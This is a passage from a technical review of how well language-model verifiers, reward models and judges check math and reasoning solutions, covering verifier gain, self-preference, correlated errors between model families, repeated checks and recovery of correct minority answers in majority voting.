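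The verifier's prompt told it to act as a teacher grading a student's answer, to reason step by step and to end with "correct" or "incorrect". A model could check its own solutions, those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues summarised each pairing by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct (the verifier's precision) minus the generator's accuracy. If the generator has accuracy $A$, and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, then

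$$\text{gain}=\frac{A\tau}{A\tau+(1-A)f}-A$$

If a generator's accuracy is 50% ($A=.5$) and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers ($\tau=.9$) and 30% of wrong ones ($f=.3$), precision is 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points over the generator's accuracy. If the false-accept rate rises to .6, the gain falls to 10 points. A verifier that accepts every answer from a 90%-accurate generator is also 90% accurate, but the gain is zero.

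Verifier gain is meant to predict the benefit of rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 pairings of 12 models, with at most ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly at ten attempts than at three.

But it can overestimate the improvement, because it pools all the problems. Suppose a generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the verifier has $\tau=.9$ and $f=.3$ on both. Pooled precision is 75%. With unlimited attempts, though, rejection sampling is right 96% of the time on the first problem and 25% on the second, an average of 61%. The gain over the generator's average of 50% is therefore 11 points, not 25. Pooling gives too little weight to hard problems, where few solutions pass the check and wrong majorities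 are common.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also better verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of the incorrect solutions that they or their family produced, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Self-checking brought almost no gain for the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

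Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. If this explanation is right, the errors left in a finished solution are mostly ones the model failed to notice while checking, and the same model is unlikely to find them on a second look.

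They measured how similar the models' solutions were by turning each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaging the cosine similarity between two models' embeddings over all problems. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both in the 24 pairings within a family and in the 108 across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. They also measured similarity by the probability the verifier gives to the generator's text. By this measure, the verifier again accepted more wrong answers as similarity rose, and its gain fell across families but not within them.

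Reasoning training widened the gap between self-checking and checking other model families' solutions. Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from self-checking than the base versions did, but they were better at checking other families' solutions, with Qwen3 improving most.

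These results are the best direct support for the view, but part of the pattern could arise without shared errors. A strong model that checks its own work has little room to gain. With $\tau=.9$ and $f=.3$ held fixed, the gain is 25 points for a generator with 50% accuracy and 6 points for one with 90%. When a strong model checks solutions from other families, many of them come from weaker models, so its cross-family gains should be larger even without shared errors. That doesn't explain the higher false-accept rates, but a strong model's remaining errors may be harder for any verifier to detect. Swapping the roles of the same two models would be a cleaner test.

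The family labels are also imperfect. All four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, yet Lu and colleagues count their pairings with Qwen models as cross-family. If a common base model causes shared errors, this labeling would make the measured advantage of cross-family checks too small.

The study has a more basic limit as a guide to choosing between voting rules, because it tests prompted models and rejection sampling, whereas a weighted vote normally uses scores from a reward model. Verifier gain also counts false accepts without regard to which answers they support, although which answers they support can decide a vote. Still, mathematics is among the better subjects for verification, since GSM8K and AIME gave larger gains than the tests of factual knowledge.

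### Familiar reasoning or hard questions

Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong solutions has two possible explanations. The model may favour reasoning that resembles its own, or it may judge solutions poorly, whoever wrote them, when it can't solve the problem itself.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers by replacing its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the competing answer the same. If the judge is as likely to choose the replacement, it has no special preference for its own work. The paper re-runs four earlier studies with this test, using 16 models and nine datasets, including MATH-500.

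The judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant once that difficulty was taken into account. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer with a probability of 30.0%, 6.5 percentage points lower than for other models' wrong answers.

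This is strong evidence against the idea that models favour their own work mostly because it is theirs. It is much weaker evidence that self-checking works, because the questions a model gets wrong are also the ones it judges badly. The finding matters more for choosing a remedy, because if the question causes the bad judgments, switching to another verifier that can't solve it either may not help.

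On a hard question, an unsure verifier leaves the weighted vote close to the plain count, while a confidently wrong one strengthens the wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues' test compares how a judge responds to its own wrong answers and to other models' wrong answers. These may be different mistakes, so the test doesn't measure whether the judge favours the particular mistake that would win a vote.

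Jin and colleagues found a larger effect with their medical images. Every verifier judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the verifier had produced it, after adjusting for each verifier's general leniency and for how easily each generator's errors passed. That would raise a wrong answer's chance of passing from 50% to between 70% and 90%. But a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it could answer. The two adjustments don't remove this difference, so the odds ratios may still include some of the effect that Roytburg and colleagues found.

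*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports similar leniency with mathematical proofs. When a generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it judged the proof less strictly than a separate verifier did. The generator was then trained to assess its own proofs and rewarded for admitting errors, on the assumption that training could reduce the leniency. Longer reasoning before the verdict may also help. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, though Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after controlling for question difficulty.

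### Wrong answers that different models share

Using a different model as the verifier only helps if its mistakes differ from the generator's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make different mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both answered wrongly.

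| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models went with higher agreement. On the HuggingFace data, with other features held constant, pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. By the same estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on Helm.

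So shared errors are associated with a common origin, but they also occur between models with different origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others, which is how the re-solving verifier described above works. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges often overrated models from their own company even more.

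Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that takes accuracy into account. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models with the same accuracies. On four-option questions, for example, two independent models that are each 80% accurate agree with probability $.8^2+.2^2/3$, or about 65%. If the observed figure is 79%, CAPA is .4. Independent models score 0, and models that always agree with full confidence score 1.

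Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and this held after they controlled for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations between .35 and .65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

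Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If this trend continues, capable verifiers with different errors will become harder to find, and a panel of different models will add less. They call their results correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, they would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

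Neither study isolates the effect of training data. Most developers train on much of the same public text, so shared data is a plausible reason for unrelated models to agree. Goel and colleagues report that the trend is stronger in instruction-tuned models and that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. This is consistent with shared data being the cause but doesn't show that it is.

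### Hard and mislabelled questions

Unrelated models could also agree on wrong answers because a question misleads almost everyone or because the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines the first possibility with Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. For each pair among 15 models, the researchers compared the average errors on each question. The correlation was .83 on average, and still about .65 in versions that limited the influence of extreme quantities. Once they subtracted the average error for each question and run, separate estimates by the same model were practically uncorrelated, so the error the estimates shared came from the question.

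Errors in the answer key can produce the same pattern. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong, and in six of those cases the key was mistaken or more than one option was right. If a verifier accepts a correct answer that the key marks wrong, a researcher who trusts the key will record a false accept.

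Wrong answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose that 2% of questions have a wrong key and that every model answers those questions correctly. On the rest, two models make errors independently and choose at random among three wrong options. If each model is wrong on 40% of the rest, the two will give the same answer on 41% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each is wrong on only 10%, the figure is 78%. It rises even though the models are no more alike, because they make fewer real errors and the questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of those marked wrong for both.

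Such flawed questions can't account for all the agreement. Bradley considers them exceptional, and every pair among the 37 models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend they found. Neither objection explains why models from the same company or with the same architecture agree more often than other pairs of similar accuracy.

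Why the verifier and the generator share an error doesn't affect a single vote. A misleading question that draws both to $w$ is as harmful as a common base model. The cause does matter when choosing another verifier, because an unrelated model should help if the error comes from a common origin but won't if the question misleads every model.

### Faulty labels and lenient verifiers

The labels used to train PRMs are another possible source of shared errors. *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels mark a step as good if at least one of eight completions from it reaches the correct answer. The generator might write these completions itself, on a problem it nearly always gets wrong. If it succeeds 5% of the time from a sound step and 3% of the time from a step that contains its usual mistake, the sound step gets a good label 34% of the time and the mistaken step 22% of the time. Because these rates are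 so close, the PRM can learn little about the mistake that produces the wrong majority.

This fault is less serious than teaching the PRM to prefer the mistake. The answer key still decides which completions count as successes, so a step that always leads to the wrong answer never gets a good label. No one has tested whether a PRM trained on such labels inflates the scores of the generator's most common wrong answers.

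Human labels have problems too. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRMs tend to give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps. On PRMBench, which tests step-by-step judgement, a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues blame the excess of correct steps in the training data and the standard cross-entropy loss, which scores each step separately.

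The proposed remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. About 26,000 pairs came from the human labels in PRM800K. Harder pairs used a later step of the same solution as the wrong choice, since a step can be true and still come too early. Training began with pairs that the PRM already ranked clearly and moved on to closer ones. The false-accept rate on PRMBench fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps that the PRM rejected rose from 4% to 13%. Training on extra data with the ordinary loss only lowered the false-accept rate to 67%.

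Agrawal and colleagues then used the PRM's scores to weight votes on 100 MATH-500 problems. They generated solutions with a Qwen model, from the same family as the PRM, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose solutions were less like the PRM's training data. PRISM improved accuracy with both, and by more with Llama. They had expected the larger gain with Llama because reward models are most likely to make mistakes on solutions unlike those they were trained on.

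This seems to conflict with what Lu and colleagues found, where the unfamiliar generator most needed a better verifier, but both effects could be real. Their experiment compares how much a repair helps two generators of different ability, and doesn't measure how often the PRM accepts each one's mistakes. A trained verifier may misjudge an unfamiliar generator because it has never seen such solutions, and a prompted verifier may misjudge a familiar generator because both make the same mistakes. Choosing the most distant model available is therefore not a safe rule.

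Some verifiers also accept too many errors, regardless of which model made them. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to very difficult problems, shows that current verifiers pass the vast majority of steps. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a verifier from ByteDance, an unrelated company, accepted it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows that GPT-5.5 makes relatively few errors of reasoning or structure in its own proofs, yet overlooks many such errors in the proofs it checks. A verifier can thus miss mistakes that it wouldn't make itself, so a high false-accept rate is not enough to show that errors are shared.

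### The limit on repeated checks

If a verifier makes some errors at random, checking each solution several times should help. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out how much, for a system that returns a solution only if it passes every one of $k$ checks. Suppose a share $p_0$ of the solutions are correct. The odds that a solution is correct are then $p_0/(1-p_0)$. In the simplest case the verifier accepts every correct solution, so all of them survive, along with some fraction $m_k$ of the wrong ones. The odds for a solution that passes all $k$ checks are

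$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{1}{m_k}$$

Suppose the verifier always accepts a share $s$ of the generator's errors. Those errors pass every check, so $m_k$ can't fall below $s$, and the odds can't exceed the prior odds divided by $s$. If each check instead caught a fixed proportion of the remaining errors, $m_k$ would shrink towards zero and the odds would grow without limit.

With $p_0=.5$ and $s=.1$, the prior odds are 1 and the limit is odds of 10, or a probability of 10/11 (91%). The table shows how quickly repeated checking approaches that limit if the verifier accepts the other 90% of errors with probability .2 at each check.

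| Checks passed | Wrong solutions left | Probability correct | If all errors were equally detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 90.9% | 99.8% |

The last column shows the prediction from the first check alone. That prediction fails because the checks remove the errors that are easy to catch and leave those the verifier is worst at catching. After the third check, almost every remaining error is one the verifier always accepts. The limit is lower on hard problems, at 53% if only one solution in ten is correct.

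Confidence also grows more slowly than expected if every error can be caught but some are much harder to catch than others. In one of Han's examples, a single check accepts 30% of wrong solutions on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong solution have a correlation of .3. Of the solutions that pass all ten checks, 98.2% are correct, compared with 99.9994% if the checks were independent.

Too many checks can also lower the share of surviving solutions that are correct if the verifier sometimes rejects correct ones. In another example, the verifier accepts correct solutions 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30% of the time. The share of survivors that are correct rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty, because the later checks remove correct solutions faster than they remove the errors that are hardest to detect.

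Errors in $s$ do the most harm to a weighted vote if they all fall on problems where the most common answer is wrong. The verifier then gives that wrong answer full weight every time. The correct answer can't get more than full weight, so no number of checks will change the result. An average of 91% could then combine near-certain success on most problems with certain failure on the rest.

Researchers can measure whether real verifiers have such blind spots. Two verdicts on each of a generator's wrong solutions are enough to estimate the correlation, but estimating the ceiling takes more. In Han's simulations, it was hardly possible with five verdicts per solution to distinguish errors that the verifier always accepts from errors it accepts 97% of the time, but it was possible with fifty. The wrong solutions must come from the generator in question, because another model's errors may be easier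 or harder for the verifier to catch.

Han has tested the method only on simulated data and knows of no such measurement for a real generator and verifier. The closest evidence in the paper is a 2025 study by Ken Tsui of 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. Tsui's figure doesn't show how many of those errors the models would still miss after repeated checks.

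## Does the verifier stay accurate where the vote is close or wrong?

Whether weighting a vote by verifier scores helps depends on the verifier's accuracy on problems where the vote is close or wrong. If 95% of the samples agree on one answer and the rest on another, a weighted vote returns the first unless the verifier scores it more than 19 times lower on average, so the verifier's accuracy hardly matters. An overall accuracy figure can therefore be misleading. Suppose the vote is right by a wide margin on 80% of problems. A verifier that is right 95% of the time on those and 50% of the time on the others has an overall accuracy of 86%, even though it does no better than chance on the problems where its scores could change the result.

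The case for weighting depends on the verifier preferring the correct answer when the vote is close or wrong. Supporters of plain counting expect weighting to correct few wrong votes, and to overturn enough correct majorities to cancel most of those gains. If errors shared by the generator and the verifier decide the outcome, the verifier's accuracy should drop on exactly these problems.

### Replacing one vote in seven

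Yang Shu measured this drop in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*. Shu drew seven solutions to a problem from one generator, marked each right or wrong with the answer key, and took the majority of the seven marks. Shu then replaced one of the seven votes with a vote from one extra model call, the verifier, and averaged the result over all seven possible replacements. The verifier's vote counts as right if it is right about the problem. Each model was about as accurate in this role as when generating solutions, so the set-up resembles using a verifier that solves the problem again and compares answers. The set-up is a diagnostic, not a usable voting rule, because the marks come from the answer key.

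Replacing one vote can change the majority only if three or four of the seven samples are right. We call these cases close votes. Let $q_3$ and $q_4$ be the shares of close votes with three and four right samples, and let $a_3$ and $a_4$ be the verifier's accuracy on each kind.

With three right samples, the majority is wrong. To correct it, the replacement has to remove one of the four wrong votes, which happens with probability 4/7, and the verifier has to be right. With four right samples, the majority is right, and it is lost if the replacement removes one of the four right votes, again with probability 4/7, and the verifier is wrong. The change in accuracy on close votes is therefore

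$$G=\frac{4}{7}\Big[q_3\,a_3-q_4\,(1-a_4)\Big]$$

In the main experiment, the generator was GPT-4o-mini and the verifier was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reasoning model from another company. Shu used 190 MATH-500 problems from the two hardest levels, all with simple numerical answers, and drew three separate panels of seven samples for each problem, 570 panels in total. Only 59 votes were close. In 33 of them, three samples were right, and the verifier was right on 31 of those. In the other 26, four samples were right, and the verifier was wrong on 6. The formula gives $\frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{31-6}{59}$, or 24.2 percentage points, which is the gain Shu observed. Because the formula is an identity, this match only checks the bookkeeping.

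Shu then swapped the two models' roles and drew two new panels per problem. Of these 380 panels, 51 had close votes. In each experiment, Shu also tried replacing the verifier with an extra draw from the generator.

| Generator | Extra vote from | Accuracy on all panels | Accuracy on close votes | Right when 3 samples are right | Right when 4 samples are right | Change on close votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
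| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 86.4% | 31 of 33 | 20 of 26 | +24.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 65.4% | 44.1% | 12 of 33 | 14 of 26 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 63.2% | 54.9% | 6 of 13 | 22 of 38 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.4% | 80.4% | 10 of 13 | 31 of 38 | +3.4 |

The 95% intervals are 14.1 to 33.7 points for the gain and −20.9 to −1.2 points for the loss. Across all panels, close or not, the changes are about +2.5 and −1.5 points.

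### Strength and origin

Coming from a different family than the generator is not enough to make a verifier useful. In the first experiment, adding DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the verifier gained 24 points, while an extra draw from the generator gained nothing. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also 22 points more accurate than the samples it voted with, so the gain could have come from its strength. The second experiment also used a verifier from another family, but one without the advantage in strength, and the result was a loss.

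The 0.0 for the extra draw is weaker evidence about shared errors than it seems. Redrawing one of the seven samples still leaves seven samples from the same generator, so the expected change is zero however the model's errors are distributed. The drop in accuracy from 65.4% to 44.1% is also unsurprising, because close votes occur mostly on problems that the generator gets right about half the time.

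The formula also shows that a verifier has to be strong relative to its generator. A verifier that is equally accurate on close votes that are right and close votes that are wrong helps only if its accuracy is above $q_4$, the share of close votes that are already right. That share was 44% for GPT-4o-mini's panels and 75% for DeepSeek's. GPT-4o-mini was right on 54.9% of DeepSeek's close votes, which is too low to help DeepSeek, but the same accuracy on GPT-4o-mini's own mix of close votes would have added about 6 points. Its errors were also nearly uncorrelated with DeepSeek's (.07). So the loss in the reversed experiment came from a weak verifier and doesn't show that shared errors do harm.

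A further test comes closer to isolating shared errors. Shu took the strong verifier from the main experiment and switched randomly chosen right verdicts to wrong until its overall accuracy fell to that of GPT-4o-mini's samples. It still added 11.5 points on the close votes. An extra vote of the same overall accuracy thus adds 11.5 points if its errors are random, and nothing if it comes from the generator. The random errors are artificial, though, and a real verifier's errors probably cluster on hard problems.

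Shu found one case that fits the third position well, but in programming. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall as the generator, Kimi-K2.7-Code. Its accuracy fell from 87.0% on all tasks to 35.7% on the close votes, where using it lowered voting accuracy by 24.5 points. Its errors correlated more with the generator's samples (.53) than those samples did with each other (.46). However, there were only 14 close votes, on nine tasks. Adding an extra draw from the generator, which should have no true effect, lowered voting accuracy on the same 14 by 12.2 points.

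The experiments lack a verifier that shares the generator's origin but is clearly stronger. Shu tried to build one without training. On the mathematics problems, neither taking the majority of 7 or 17 other samples as a single vote nor prompting GPT-4o-mini to check meticulously improved accuracy. On programming tasks, majorities of 7 and 25 samples were about 5 points more accurate than single samples. None of the five attempts produced a statistically significant gain on close votes.

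### The same test with real answers

Marking votes right or wrong counts all wrong answers as one answer, so a wrong verdict does more harm than it would in ordinary use. In a real vote, a weak verifier that gets the problem wrong often gives an answer nobody else gave, and that single vote can't win.

Shu therefore repeated the analysis with the actual answers, replacing one of the seven with the verifier's own answer and counting ties as wrong. One replacement can now change the result if the leading answer is at most two votes ahead, as it was in 158 of the 570 panels. The strong verifier still gained 15.0 points on these panels. With the roles reversed, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant.

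The extra draw from GPT-4o-mini gained 4.5 points in this analysis, with an interval of 0.9 to 8.3. Shu attributes this to the fresh draw's tendency to land on the answer the generator gives most often. But the argument about seven draws applies here too, so the expected gain is zero if the extra draw was made in the same way as the others. Chance, or some small difference in procedure, can evidently produce an effect of this size with an interval that excludes zero. The −11.2 therefore also calls for caution, since its interval only just excludes zero. Shu also chose configurations in response to earlier results and didn't correct the intervals for the number of comparisons.

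The study shows that replacing right-or-wrong votes with a weak verifier's verdicts can do harm. It doesn't show that weighted voting does harm, where a verifier scores every sample and can overturn leads of more than one vote. Shu didn't test a trained reward model, and only conjectures that shared errors explain why the best weight for a PRM is sometimes negative.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, ran a larger test that used real answers throughout, with 150 questions from five recent mathematics contests and three open reasoning models. The starting answer was the majority vote over 16 solutions. A second model, the helper, then solved the problem eight times, and its answer replaced the vote if enough of the eight solutions agreed on it. The table shows the change in accuracy when the threshold was five of eight.

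| Generator | Accuracy of its vote | Helper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 69.6% | Qwen3-30B | +14.0 |
| R1-8B | 69.6% | gpt-oss-20b | +7.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.3% | Qwen3-30B | +4.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.3% | R1-8B | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.2% | R1-8B | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.2% | gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 |

As in Shu's results, stronger helpers brought gains and weaker ones brought small, non-significant losses. On average, the stronger helpers corrected about nine wrong votes and overturned about 0.5 right ones per 100 cases. A helper's origin seems to matter less than its strength here. R1-8B, a Qwen3 model trained on another company's outputs, gained twice as much from its relative Qwen3-30B as from the unrelated gpt-oss-20b. By its own vote, gpt-oss-20b was only three points less accurate than Qwen3-30B.

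When R1-8B was the generator, the helper's eight solutions alone did slightly better than the combined rule, which raises the question of why anyone would keep the weaker model's vote. The same question applies to Shu's main experiment, where one call to the verifier was right 86.1% of the time and one sample from the generator 64.1%. A verifier that has to solve the problem itself is mostly useful when it is stronger than the generator, and then it may be simpler to use it as the generator.

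Asking the same model again helped little. When R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B had voted for a wrong answer, the same model produced eight more solutions. At least five of the eight agreed on the same wrong answer in 31% of cases, and on a different answer in 4.5%. In most of the remaining cases, the new solutions were split.

### Mistakes that are harder to detect

A verifier that reads solutions should depend less on its own ability to solve the problem. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this holds by using 15 language models as generative verifiers of each other's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems.

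Verifiers generally rejected fewer wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution. Shared errors could account for part of this example, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

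Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak generators leave visible faults, such as contradictions, while strong ones make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. When another model looked for surface-level errors, it found fewer in the stronger generators' solutions. If this explanation is right, a verifier could miss a mistake it wouldn't make itself, because a missed case followed by ten sound steps would be hard for any reader to notice.

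In a weighted vote, a verifier that accepts every correct solution can overturn a wrong answer's lead of up to 3.1 to 1 if it rejects 68% of the solutions with that answer, but only 1.2 to 1 if it rejects 17%. These are upper limits, because verifiers also accept fewer correct solutions on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues traced many of these false rejections to the verifier's own attempt to solve the problem. In their harder group of problems, 39% of the critiques that rejected a correct solution contained a mistake in that attempt.

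A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, verifier accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for verifiers that were better at solving problems. This measure gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so chance is 50%. When a strong generator wrote the solutions, GPT-4o had little advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and using either one raised accuracy by at most about 10 points.

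These results support the worry behind the third position, but not its explanation. When a generator improves, the wrong majority answers that remain are likely to come with convincing solutions, whichever model family the verifier belongs to. But Zhou and colleagues averaged the rejection rate over all of a generator's wrong solutions and didn't measure it separately for wrong answers that win the vote.

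### Recovering a correct minority answer

In Ma and Zhang's data, when the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples only 43% of the time, so even perfect verifier scores would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

Identifying correct minority answers is hard, partly because most minority answers are wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, of which only GSM8K is purely mathematical. The models ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. GPT-4o then read each debate and chose a side. It sided with the minority in 70 of the 175 cases where the minority was right (40%) and in 94 of the 511 where it was wrong (18%). Overall accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points because wrong minorities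 were almost three times as common as correct ones.

He and colleagues did better with a small classifier trained on features of the debate, such as who changed sides and who brought in new arguments. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. On GSM8K it made 11 correct reversals and no wrong ones, although they chose its threshold for each benchmark using the same questions it was tested on, which inflates the result.

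Stronger models recover minority answers at similar rates. In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) had one model attempt each question with four strategies, including debate, planning and parallel search, and then choose among the four results. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions across many subjects. They measured recovery on questions where one attempt was right but at least two others agreed on a wrong answer.

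| Model | Correct answer outvoted | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 58 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 170 | 56 | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 206 | 61 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 46 | 22% |

A majority vote gets none of these questions right by construction, so any recovery looks like an improvement. Picking one of the four attempts at random would recover 25%, which is a better baseline, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is clearly good by that standard. Kankariya and Arık report a net accuracy gain of 2.1 to 2.4 points, but this is the number of recoveries divided by the number of questions, which leaves out any correct majorities that the same step overturned. When all four attempts disagreed, one of them was right on 20.7% of questions, and Gemini 3 Flash chose it on 5.8%, about what chance would give.

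In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained AggLM, a small model based on Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions and write a final one, rewarding it whenever its answer was right. AggLM can combine parts of several solutions, so it may reach answers that none of the eight contains. The training data included every set of eight in which the majority was wrong, plus half as many sets in which it was right. With this mix, AggLM scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 46.1% when trained only on wrong majorities and 46.7% when trained on all the available sets.

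Zhao and colleagues compared it with the plain vote and with a vote weighted by AceMath-72B, a reward model for mathematics. The accuracies are averages over AIME 2024 and 2025 and two years of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a harder contest. Each set has 30 problems.

| Generator | One sample | Majority vote | Weighted vote | AggLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 7.9 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 19.9 |
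| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 33.0 | 42.4 | 36.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 57.8 | 65.3 | 56.0 | 68.9 |

Weighting helped when the generator was weak and did serious harm when it was strong. This is consistent with stronger generators making more convincing mistakes, but I would be cautious about the size of the harm.

In the last row, the weighted vote does worse than a single sample, which is odd because the rule still counts agreement between samples. One possible cause is the scale of the scores, since extra votes can lower an answer's total if the reward model gives negative scores.

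AggLM started from the same model as the generator in the first two rows, and it still improved on the vote in both. It also improved on the vote of Qwen3-8B, which solves far more of these problems than AggLM does. So a model can usefully check a generator that shares its origin or is stronger, at least if the checking model reads the solutions and has learned from labels. AggLM's advantage was largest when the leading answer had few of the eight votes, and it did about as well as the plain vote when the majority was large. There is little sign that it corrects a large majority that is wrong.

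Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, directly test a generator that weights its own votes. They trained a model based on Llama-3.1-8B to solve problems and then judge its own solutions. The model first learned to imitate a larger model's verdicts, and in a final stage reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct verdicts. The table compares plain and weighted votes over eight solutions before and after that final stage.

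| Benchmark | Before: plain | Before: weighted | After: plain | After: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 65.3 |
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 20.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 30.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.2 | 25.9 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.6 | 35.0 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

After the last stage, weighting helped on all five sets, up from two before, but some of the gains were tiny. The gain on AMC 2023 was about one problem, and the gain on GPQA Diamond was probably luck, because the verdicts there were barely better than chance (51.8% correct).

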